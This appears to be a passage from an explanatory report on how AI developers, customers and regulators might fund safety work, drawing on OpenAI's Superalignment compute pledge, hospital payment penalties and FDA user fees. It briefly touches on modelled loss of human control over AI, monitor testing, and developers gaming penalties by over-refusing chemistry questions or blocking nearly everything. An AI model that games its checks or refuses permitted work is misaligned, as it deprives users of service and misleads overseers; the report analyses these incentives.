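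A reserve is only an accounting entry, though, and the company may hold no cash to back it. Managers can also understate it to make profits look better. It covers only losses the company expects to pay, so it leaves out harm to third parties who never file a claim.

An AI developer could fix that last problem in its internal accounts by charging each product for the whole expected loss from its failures, including losses to people outside the company. At 10 failures per million requests, the invented assistant's checks cost more than they save the company, but a product team charged for everyone's losses would save $30,000 a day by spending $10,500 on the checks. The charge moves money within the company, perhaps into a central safety fund, and makes the team's decision match the public interest. The arrangement lasts only as long as senior managers will accept lower profits.

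Companies can also put part of the savings from fewer failures back into quality work. This suits the early years of a programme, when savings are large. Halving defects for the first time saves the hose maker $500,000 a year, but the fourth halving saves only $62,500, and keeping defects low still costs money every year. Reinvestment also fails when someone else gets the savings. The coding agent's second monitor lowered total costs by $2.5 million, but the agent's developer lost $0.5 million and so had no savings to reinvest.

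### Whether quality programmes paid

The best-known evidence comes from companies that won quality awards for total quality management (TQM), which makes quality the job of every department. *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) compared winners with similar companies over ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it. The change in operating income was 107% higher for winners on average and 48% higher at the median, so a minority of winners did much better than the rest. The change in sales was 64% higher on average and 24% higher at the median.

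According to Quality Digest, the research covered nearly 600 publicly traded companies that had won awards, three quarters of them manufacturers. The awards came from about 140 organisations, including government bodies and large customers such as the big American carmakers.

These results support quality budgets less strongly than they appear to. Companies win awards for programmes that worked, so the sample leaves out companies that spent as much and failed. A carmaker that gives a supplier an award may also be planning to buy more from it, which would raise the supplier's sales even if the programme had no effect. Winners had increased their capital spending more than the other companies before the award, so new plants may explain some of the growth. The study found only weak evidence that winners controlled costs better, although quality-cost accounting predicts lower failure costs.

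Share prices give some evidence that awards don't simply go to companies that are already doing well. *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* found no difference between winners and comparable companies during the five years when the winners were putting their programmes in place. Over the next five years, winners' shares did 38% to 46% better on average, depending on the comparison group. The judges may still have recognised well-run companies before investors did. The five-year wait is the more useful finding for a budget holder, because a company that judged the programme by its share price each year could have cancelled it before seeing any benefit.

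Certification is less selective than an award. A company can meet ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality, without being outstanding.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

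Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. A company may seek certification because it has just won a customer who requires it, and the new customer would then explain the growth. *The Financial Impact of a Withdrawn ISO 9001 Certificate* studied 143 Portuguese companies that had lost their certification and found no significant difference in profitability or sales growth between them and matched companies. The companies may have kept their good practices after losing the certificate, or the certificate may never have made much difference to them.

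The studies suggest that companies can afford serious quality programmes and often do well with them. They don't show how much of that success the programmes caused, or compare ways of funding the programmes. The injury costs are a warning for AI developers, because a programme that pleases customers may do little about harm that customers don't see.

### OpenAI's 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It called a new Superalignment team its main bet but expected other teams to contribute. This research was to be in addition to safety work on current products such as ChatGPT, so monitoring customers' traffic would not have counted towards the 20%.

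OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to 20%. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips.

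One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned three possible readings. These give very different amounts of compute. Suppose a company can use 100 units of compute a year when it makes the promise, and its capacity then doubles every year. The table shows the reserved compute as a share of each year's capacity under each reading.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
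|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the last reading, the company could give a team 1% in its first year without breaking its promise. Tech Brew summarises a later New Yorker report that put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Old chips do less computation per hour, so a promise counted in chip-hours can provide less computation than it seems to.

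Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which makes a serious shortage very likely even if the exact share is uncertain. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. They thought the team had lost the only member influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the reservation depended on executives who were also deciding what other teams would get.

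### Proposals for a minimum share

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic estimates goes to safety, but the two shares aren't directly comparable because budgets also include salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety.

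In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum shares of compute as part of a plan to slow the most advanced AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* tentative and said they had spent most of a week on them. According to Gan's summary, the plan would set minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which models may help with research, and set a monthly ceiling on risk. The minimum for customers would stop a company from meeting its safety share entirely by serving fewer people.

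Dean and Larsen gave example figures for a later version. Capability research falls from 64% of compute to about 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Other research and monitors against misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Monitors therefore use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, both before and after the change. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay very rapid, AI-driven progress by a year.

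### Who should give up the compute

Reserving more compute for safety leaves a lab with less for serving customers or for capability research. Gan's model covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Without intervention, capability research gets 50% of compute, customers 45% and safety 5%, while total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of that loss from then on.

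If the company takes extra safety compute from serving customers, they get less service during the 18 months, but capability research stays on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, development slows. This leaves more time to build up safety knowledge before each advance, but the dangerous period lasts longer. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when development ends.

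The loss from that wait depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use. Gan compares the options at a point where safety already has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%. Service is measured in the model's own units, and risk as cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

| Source of extra safety compute | Customers' share after development | Service lost per percentage point moved | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
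|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 95%, all the freed chips | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research | 45%, none of them | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source if they could use all the freed chips, and capability research is cheaper if they could use none. To find where the answer changes, Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of customers' compute. When development ends, that value therefore jumps by:

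jump = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) − 1

If customers' share of compute is 35.2% before development ends, the jump is 64% if their share then rises to 95%, and 13% if it rises only to 45%. The two sources cost the same at a jump of 34%, when customers' share rises to 63.5%. Extra safety compute should therefore come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of compute once development ends, and from capability research if they could use less.

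The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50%, taking compute from it causes less delay and the threshold rises to 97.4%, so the extra safety compute should come from research no matter how many chips customers could use. Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose financial statements imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the true research share could be below the 64% at which the answer changes.

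In Gan's main scenario, customers may lose about two months' worth of normal service over the period. Raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Concentrating the same loss of service early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. That plan starts with more than a third of compute going to safety and cuts the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

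The 75% starting risk and the productivity of safety research are both judgements. The first comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the second so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40%. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach lowers the risk to 14%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, so the fall to 51% is not evidence that a real safety budget would work this well. The 63.5% threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, but it does depend on how productive safety research is and how much customers value extra service.

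The model also covers only safety research. A developer can't do most of its live monitoring early and then stop, because monitoring has to continue for as long as the system handles traffic.

### A share, a ratio to usage, or a ratio to risk

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on compute, answers 5 billion requests and measures 10 failures per million. It could reserve $10 million for safety under any of three rules: 10% of its compute budget, $2,000 per million requests, or $1 million for each failure per million. The three rules give the same amount in a normal year but very different amounts when something goes wrong.

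| What goes wrong | Fixed share | Ratio to usage | Ratio to measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget falls by 40% | $6 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Requests fall by 40% | $10 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Failure rate doubles | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Tests start missing half the failures | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |

**A fixed share** is easy to state and gives safety staff a predictable budget. Gan's finding that committing early usually adds little risk gives it some support. In the main scenario, early commitment raised risk by at most 0.15 percentage points, though the increase reached 5.9 points when safety work also improved capability.

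The rule rewards spending whether or not it improves safety. A developer that makes its classifiers twenty times cheaper has to spend the savings on something else, which could be better tests or waste. The easiest way to cheat is to label other work as safety, so the rule needs audited compute records. A company can also meet its share with old chips, or postpone most of the work to the final year. In a recession, the amount reserved falls with the budget, even if just as many people use the product.

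**A ratio to usage** suits monitors and human review, whose workload grows with traffic. It encourages a company to cover every request, but the company can meet the ratio with expensive checks that catch very little. The company can also leave some traffic out of the count, such as contractors' conversations or its own agents' work. The rule sets nothing aside before a model has users, when testing can prevent the most harm. If customers leave after a scandal, the safety budget shrinks just as the company needs to find out what went wrong.

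**Setting the budget as a ratio to measured risk** directs money to where failures are most common. However, a company can then save money by looking for failures less carefully, while the safety team has an incentive to find more of them because that increases its budget. The company also has to spend the most in a year when it may already be paying for refunds and lawyers.

A capability score is harder for a safety team to influence than a failure count. The short forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that safety's share reach 25% when models score 205 on an index that combines many benchmarks, which is higher than any model now on sale scores. The share would then keep rising. The 25% is based on the share of nuclear plants' construction costs that goes to safety, which is a loose comparison. Capability is also only a rough guide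 to danger, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gan's model instead supports spending most heavily on safety research before AI models become so capable.

A developer can fund different kinds of safety work by different rules. It can reserve a set share of research compute for safety research, larger in the early years, and fund live monitoring and review in proportion to usage. For incidents, it can build up a reserve in good years and draw on it when measured failures rise. Random audits need their own fixed budget, so that finding fewer failures never reduces their funding.

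OpenAI's experience suggests that a company should put in writing, before the first dispute, which chips count, how to convert old ones into a common unit, how much compute the team gets each quarter, and who can refuse a request. The company should publish the promised and delivered amounts side by side every quarter. Its executives could still break the promise, but staff and investors would find out within three months.

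## Payment rules and purchase contracts that cover checking

A company's executives can break a promise to their own staff, but customers, insurers and governments can also pressure the company from outside, because they decide what to pay for and on what terms. Most of the evidence on whether such pressure works comes from hospitals, where Medicare has tried several payment rules meant to reduce harm to patients.

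### Five ways to pay for checking

| Payment rule | Who carries the risk | How a seller can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Include checking in the price | The buyer, who can't see whether the checks took place | Check less and keep the difference |
| Pay for checks separately | The buyer, who pays whether or not the checks catch anything | Run many cheap checks that catch little |
| Refuse to pay for failures | The seller, even for failures it couldn't have prevented | Record fewer failures, or turn away difficult cases |
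| Pay for results | The seller, who may miss a target through bad luck | Pick easy cases, or improve only what the buyer measures |
| Buy only from sellers that do certain checks | The seller for the cost of the checks, the buyer for any failures | Prepare for the audit and lapse afterwards |

How well these rules work depends on how much the developer loses for each failure. At 10 failures per million requests, the hypothetical assistant fails 100 times a day. If the developer sold answers at their cost of $0.01 each, customers who refused to pay for the failed ones would withhold $1 a day. That is $0.01 per failure, far below the $175 at which the developer would break even on its checks. If half of all failures are never discovered, the penalty for each known failure has to be $350.

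Paying separately for checks avoids this problem but can fund the wrong checks. If a customer paid $5 for each human review that costs the developer $4, the developer would profit from sending more harmless requests to reviewers, even though human review was already the least worthwhile part of its checking.

When payment depends on results, a developer can earn it by chance. A customer that sends a million requests a month should expect 10 failures, but the number will vary between about 4 and 17 even if nothing changes. A developer offered a bonus for each month with fewer than 8 failures would earn it about one month in five without improving anything.

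### Medicare's refusal to pay for complications

Medicare pays a hospital a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses and treatment. A complication could move the stay into a higher-paying category, which is one reason complications sometimes raised hospitals' margins. In October 2008, Medicare stopped making this extra payment for eight complications it considered preventable, though hospitals still received the basic amount.

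*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) tested the policy with data from 398 hospitals and health systems between January 2006 and March 2011. The study tracked two infections that the policy covered, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) and urinary infections from catheters. For comparison, it also tracked pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy didn't cover.

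All three infections had been declining long before the policy. After allowing for those trends, the rate after the policy was 1.00 times the earlier rate for bloodstream infections, 1.03 times for urinary infections and 0.99 times for pneumonia. None of these differs reliably from no change. Hospitals with many Medicare patients had more money at stake but did no better than the others.

*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) reported a more favourable result for the same two infections. The infection data came from about 600 to 700 hospitals in a nursing-quality database. Infection rates had been rising, though not statistically significantly, and began to fall after October 2008. The trends in serious pressure ulcers and in falls that injured patients did not change.

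Waters and colleagues studied more hospitals but had only nine months of infection data from before the policy, whereas Lee and colleagues had 33. A short baseline makes it easy to mistake a random rise for a trend, so Lee's study is better evidence on whether the policy changed anything. The decline could also have another cause. In 2006, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan reported cutting bloodstream infections by up to 66%, and hospitals elsewhere began to copy them.

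Waters and colleagues think the payment rule helped where hospitals already knew what to do. Staff could prevent infections by inserting lines in a sterile way and removing catheters earlier, but had no comparable method for preventing falls. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, payers' penalties are probably less likely to make AI developers invent new checks than to make them use existing ones.

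Another favourable result is less consistent. *Effect of Medicare's nonpayment program on HACs* (Mathias, 2016) summarises an analysis of nearly 868,000 Medicare patients. The analysis divided hospitals into quarters by how much they depended on Medicare and compared each quarter with the least dependent one. Complications in general fell more in the second quarter, and urinary infections fell more in the third. If money had driven the change, the declines should have grown steadily with dependence on Medicare.

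### Penalties for the worst quarter

Medicare later added the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores. It penalised 724 hospitals in its first year, fiscal 2015.

Hospitals just above and just below the penalty line are very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the penalty. This comparison used Medicare claims from 3,238 hospitals, covering about 15.5 million patients. The penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer complications per 1,000 stays, against an average of 2.72 at the penalised hospitals. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more, so the data are compatible with either a drop of about a fifth or a small rise. Deaths and readmissions didn't change significantly either.

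This method can miss some of the programme's effect, because a hospital that narrowly escapes a penalty may also work harder to avoid one next year. Two other studies looked at the programme as a whole. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after two operations that the programme covered with infections after operations it didn't, before and after it began, and found no significant effect. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program Is Not Associated With Additional Patient Safety Improvement* summarises research by Kyle Sheetz and colleagues, who studied Michigan surgical records from 2010 to 2018 and also found no improvement beyond existing trends. Three different methods gave similar results, so a large benefit is unlikely.

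The programme's design may be part of the reason. Sheetz pointed out that reducing falls and reducing bloodstream infections can take completely unrelated work, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*. A single score for many conditions gives a hospital little idea of where to start. Medicare also tended to announce scoring changes after the scored period had ended, when hospitals could no longer respond. The penalised hospitals were more often large teaching hospitals with many poor patients, so the penalty took money from hospitals with some of the hardest cases.

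### Bonuses at the Premier hospitals

The Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration paid hospitals in the top tenth on quality measures a bonus of 2% of Medicare payments, and those in the next tenth 1% (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013, *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance*). A hospital with an average chance of winning could therefore expect a bonus of 0.3%, and would lose money on any quality programme that cost more than that unless the programme brought other savings.

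*The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths within 30 days at the 252 Premier hospitals with those at 3,363 hospitals that published their quality scores but received no bonuses. The study covered more than 6 million patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery between 2003 and 2009.

| Deaths within 30 days | Premier hospitals | Other hospitals |
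|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.33% | 12.40% |
| After six years | 11.82% | 11.74% |

Deaths fell at the same rate in both groups. The bonuses also made no difference at hospitals that started with poor results, or for conditions where survival counted towards the bonus. Premier hospitals had volunteered, and 90% of them were private non-profit institutions, compared with 61% of the others. Volunteers are usually keener than average, which would tend to make the programme look more effective than it was.

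The bonuses changed the care that hospitals recorded giving. *The Effects of Pay for Performance in Hospitals* (2014) reports that over two years, Premier hospitals improved more than others on measures such as giving aspirin to heart-attack patients, but most of that lead was gone after five years. Healthcare Dive reports a later comparison of early and late adopters, which found that the late adopters had caught up on these measures, presumably because scores were already close to the maximum, which would leave little for further bonuses to improve.

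England copied the Premier programme in 24 hospitals in the north-west in 2008. Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues analysed 1.8 million admissions for eight conditions, three of which counted towards the bonuses, in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (2014). Deaths from those three conditions fell during the first 18 months, but Kristensen and colleagues found that the reduction did not last to 42 months.

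### Small sums, old trends and changed records

Arnold Epstein, one of Jha's co-authors, blamed the size of the incentives and their targets, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The sums were certainly small. For a hospital with $200 million in total income, $80 million of it from Medicare, they would have been roughly these:

| Programme | Most the hospital could gain or lose in a year |
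|---|---|
| Non-payment from 2008 | Less than $200,000 |
| Penalty for the worst quarter | $800,000 |
| Premier bonus | $1.6 million |

But a bigger budget doesn't guarantee a better result. When almost everyone meets the targets, most of the money goes to work people were already doing. British family doctors signed a contract in 2004 that tied much larger sums to 146 quality indicators. According to Irshad and colleagues, doctors earned nearly 97% of the available points and an average of £25,000 more each, and the contract cost £1.76 billion more than the health service had planned.

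Some care improved after the contract took effect, but the improvement had begun earlier. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a study of 400,000 patients with high blood pressure over 84 months. The share starting treatment was already rising slightly when the contract took effect, and the payments had no detectable effect on quality. Comparing only the averages before and after would have credited the contract with a rise that had already begun. Similarly, an AI customer that introduces a penalty for failures just as the developer releases a better model can credit the penalty with improvements that came from the model.

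Medicare also penalises hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days, and recorded readmissions fell after the penalty began. Some of the fall may have come from a change in electronic claims that let hospitals list more diagnoses. This made patients look sicker in the records, so the same number of readmissions gave a better risk-adjusted score.

The readmission penalties probably still did some good. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that the rules affected to different degrees and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty. Deaths from heart attacks also fell. But better care explained only about half of the decrease in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively. Hoffman and Yakusheva, in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions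 Reduction Program*, found larger improvements at hospitals with more money at stake. This is weaker evidence, because those hospitals had started with unusually bad figures, which tend to improve by themselves.

An AI developer can be selective in the same way. If it pays a penalty for every harmful answer about chemistry, its cheapest option may be to refuse chemistry questions. A contract that penalises failures therefore also needs to limit false alarms.

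### Australia's trial year

Australia has the most encouraging result. In July 2018 it began deducting the extra cost of 13 kinds of complication from the funding of its 692 public hospitals. Slawomirski, Otahal and colleagues estimated in *Financial penalty associated with a decline in hospital-acquired complications in Australia* (2025) that complications fell by 17% (confidence interval 12% to 22%). Using a second statistical model, they estimated that the share of stays with a complication fell by 24%, or about 99,000 fewer affected patients over three years.

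The deductions came to about 1% of hospital funding, more than ten times the share at stake under Medicare's 2008 policy, but Slawomirski and colleagues doubt that money was the main cause of the improvement. Australia had spent six years designing the scheme with doctors and patients. Most of the improvement came in the final year before the penalty, when officials told each state how much it would lose but deducted nothing.

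There were no unpenalised hospitals to compare with, and other national safety campaigns were running at the same time. Slawomirski and colleagues therefore used other diagnoses that patients acquired in hospital as a comparison, and these fell by only about 5% in the best-fitting model. They also looked for signs that hospitals were relabelling complications as problems patients had arrived with, and found none. This is fairly convincing evidence that recorded complications fell, but weaker evidence that a penalty alone would have the same effect elsewhere.

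A large AI customer could copy the trial year at little expense by sending the developer a monthly statement, for 12 months, of the penalties it would have charged. The two could then argue about what counts as a failure before any money depended on the answer. Slawomirski and colleagues warn against simply raising the penalty afterwards. Nurses who fear a penalty for falls may keep patients in bed, which can cause other complications.

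### How Medicare pays for clinical AI

US payers mostly pay for clinical AI each time a hospital or doctor uses it. Since 2021, for example, doctors have had a billing code for software that reports signs of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a doctor's interpretation. The normal payment for a hospital stay usually has to cover the cost of software used during the stay.

Medicare makes an exception for some new technologies and pays hospitals an add-on, usually for two or three years. The add-on is generally 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the amount by which the stay costs more than the normal payment, whichever is less. If software costs $1,600 per patient and the stay costs $1,000 more than the normal payment, the add-on is $650. In 2020 Medicare approved an add-on of up to $1,040 per patient for stroke-detection software from the company Viz.ai.

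In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed its first standard way of paying for AI diagnostic software in outpatient care. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for algorithms that use patient data to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. The category has 36 billing codes, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). For 2027, 21 of them would move to temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates while CMS works out a permanent method. Under a related proposal, laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm would move from the laboratory fee schedule to the physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. CMS finalised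 the physician fee schedule on 4 November. The final rules are the better source for hospitals' budget figures.

All of these payments are for using software. A hospital receives more money if it uses a tool on more patients, but nothing extra if it spends a month checking whether the tool still works. It has to fund monitoring after installation from whatever is left of the per-use payment.

### What monitoring costs a hospital

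The amount left over depends on the number of patients. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so monitoring means comparing their reports with the tool's results. An analyst spends 10 hours a month on this at $80 an hour. The tool is also retested after each of its two software updates a year, at $10,000 per retest. Doctors settle disagreements between the tool and the radiologists, which costs an average of $4.80 per scan.

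| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Analyst and retesting | $29,600 | $29,600 |
| Settling disagreements | $9,600 | $96,000 |
| **Monitoring cost per scan** | **$19.60** | **$6.28** |

If the payer pays $50 per scan and the supplier charges $40, the large hospital can cover its monitoring, but the small one is $19,200 a year short. This helps explain why so many US hospitals haven't tested their models locally. Raising the rate to $60 would cover the small hospital but give the large one about $275,000 a year more than its monitoring costs. It would be much cheaper to pay each hospital $29,600 a year plus $4.80 per scan for monitoring, on condition that it reports the results.

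Small hospitals also get less information for their money. If 5% of scans show bleeding, a hospital that does 2,000 scans a year sees about 100 cases in that time, enough to measure a 90% detection rate only to within about six percentage points. Several hospitals would notice a decline sooner if they pooled their results, and a payer that receives data from all of them is well placed to pool them.

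Recent US proposals go only part of the way towards paying for ongoing checks. The Health Tech Investment Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would keep AI-enabled devices in temporary Medicare payment groups for at least five years, giving Medicare time to collect data on what they cost. The interim rates that CMS proposed for 2027 follow the 2026 rates, so they don't depend on how well a tool performs. Medicare's ACCESS model, announced in December 2025, comes closest. It pays organisations that use technology to manage chronic illness, but pays the full amount only if enough patients meet targets such as lower blood pressure. A clinic could meet those targets with a poor algorithm and good nurses, so ACCESS doesn't replace monitoring of the software.

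### Car makers and their suppliers

Car makers have a more direct way to make suppliers pay for failures. When a part fails under warranty, the dealer repairs the car at the manufacturer's expense, and the manufacturer then recovers some of the cost from the company that made the part. Since nobody can examine every failed part, the two companies often inspect a sample and apply the result to all claims:

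supplier's payment = number of claims × share of failures that are the supplier's fault × cost per claim

Suppose a car maker has 5,000 warranty claims for brake hoses at $300 each. Engineers examine 100 of the returned hoses and find that 40 had a manufacturing defect, 35 were fitted badly at the car factory, and 25 had nothing wrong with them. The hose maker then pays 40% of $1.5 million, or $600,000. Companies usually argue about the hoses with no fault. If the car maker succeeded in blaming the hose maker for those too, the bill would rise to $975,000.

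This gives the hose maker a much stronger reason to test than losing the price of a hose would. It also works for very large failures if the supplier can pay. In 2021, General Motors recovered about $1.9 billion of an estimated $2 billion in recall costs from its supplier LG after battery fires in the Chevrolet Bolt. But the airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017 under the cost of its recalls, and car makers paid much of the expense.

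Car makers therefore check how suppliers work as well as seeking compensation. They commonly require suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, a car-industry quality standard, and German manufacturers also use a process audit called VDA 6.3. The auditor follows production, asks how staff would notice a fault at each step, and grades the process. A supplier with a bad grade can lose new orders before any of its parts have failed. Warranty claims complement these audits because a supplier can tidy up for an announced audit but can't easily prepare for claims that arrive two years later.

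### What AI contracts promise

AI customers have much weaker terms. The standard commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 capped liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses and made customers responsible for deciding whether the model's output suited their purpose and when a person should review it. The developers gave more protection against copyright claims, agreeing to defend customers who faced them.

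A cap like this would give the shop whose order records the coding agent deleted very little compensation. If the shop paid $1,200 a year for the agent, it could recover at most 2% of its $60,000 in lost profit, and perhaps nothing if a court considered the loss indirect. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but even they usually find it easier to get promises about uptime, with a credit on the bill if the service goes down, than promises about how much of their traffic a monitor checks.

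Legislation can override some of these limits. Under EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to people injured by a defect. The rules also cover lost data, but not data used professionally, so they wouldn't help the shop.

Copying the car makers' terms would be difficult because a failed AI answer leaves no part to send back. The customer and the developer need logs to work out whether the model, the monitor or the customer's settings caused the failure. A customer that insists on zero data retention may therefore give up the evidence for its claim. Keeping encrypted logs in the customer's cloud account, as Anthropic's newer arrangement allows, would solve much of this problem if the contract also specified who may examine them after an incident.

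Real failures are often too rare to base payments on, but a contract can specify tests of the monitor. Suppose the developer promises a detection rate of 60%, and each quarter the customer inserts 200 known failures into the traffic. A monitor with a 60% detection rate will catch 120 of them on average. If the developer owes a refund whenever the monitor catches fewer than 106, this monitor will trigger a refund in about 2% of quarters, while one whose detection rate has dropped to 50% will trigger a refund in nearly 80%.

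The refund has to be larger than what the developer would save by weakening the monitor. The customer also has to keep changing the planted failures, or the developer can train its monitor to recognise them. The contract should limit false alarms in the same test, for example by adding 2,000 harmless requests and capping how many the monitor may block. Otherwise the developer could pass by blocking nearly everything.

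## Fees, levies and insurance premiums

A customer who negotiates a strong contract pays for checks that also protect other customers, and may lose those checks when the developer has a bad year. Regulators and insurers can instead collect money from a whole industry and spend it on checks that no single company would fund.

Suppose ten AI developers of equal size suffer from the same kinds of failure. An outside laboratory that studied those failures and published its results would cost $20 million a year and save each developer $5 million a year. A single developer that paid the full cost would lose $15 million, but if all ten pay $2 million, each gains $3 million. The payment has to be compulsory, because a developer that refused would save $2 million and could still read the results. Compulsory payment also prevents any developer from undercutting the others on price by not paying.

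Pooled money is also steadier than a share of one company's budget. If one of the ten developers loses 40% of its revenue, a levy on all ten raises only 4% less. Pooling doesn't help in a slump that hits the whole industry, so the fund needs a reserve.

### How US drug user fees work

A user fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for the regulator's work on them. The best-documented example is the fee that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale in the United States.

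In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a drug application. *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2008) reports an FDA estimate that each month of delay cost a manufacturer about $10 million. The FDA had wanted to charge fees for decades, but companies feared that the money would go to the Treasury instead of the agency. They accepted fees in 1992 in return for target review times and a promise that the money would add to public funding, not replace it.

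Congress sets a base amount in law, and the FDA adjusts it each year for inflation, workload and the size of its reserve. For fiscal 2025 this gave a target of $1.479 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Annual fees on products already approved provide 80% of the target, and fees on new applications provide 20%. The FDA then divides each part by the number of payers it expects:

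annual fee per product = 80% of target revenue ÷ expected number of fee-paying products

With about 2,930 products expected, the annual fee was about $404,000 per product. Companies paid it for only 2,781, so these fees raised 5% less than planned. For fiscal 2027, RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives an annual fee of $416,857 per product and $4.6 million for an application with clinical data. Small companies' first applications and drugs for rare diseases can be exempt. In 2025, companies paid nothing for about 43% of applications, weighted by the fee each would have owed.

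The FDA pools the fees it collects, so a company's fee doesn't go specifically to its own review. In fiscal 2024, application fees were 25% below their estimate, but annual fees were 6% above theirs, and the total was only 0.12% short. The agency aims to keep 10 to 14 weeks of spending in reserve, and had about 11.5 weeks' worth at the end of fiscal 2025.

The law lets the FDA spend fees only if public funding stays above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. This is meant to stop Congress from replacing taxes with fees. In 2025 the agency had to spend at least $288 million of public money on drug review. It spent $399 million, but fees still covered 77% of the programme's costs.

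That rule protects the amount of funding but not the number of staff. Between 1992 and 2007, publicly funded posts in the human drugs programme fell from 2,390 to 1,772, while fees paid for 1,143 new ones. More than half of the new posts only replaced lost ones. Money also doesn't guarantee that an agency can hire. The 2025 fees included an adjustment for extra workload, but by the end of the year the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts it had created with money from such adjustments.

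Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes more than a year of negotiations with industry before the FDA published its proposal in August 2026. The agency must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. Regular renewal lets Congress correct mistakes, but it also lets the companies that pay the fees bargain over the regulator's goals.

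### Faster reviews first, safety monitoring later

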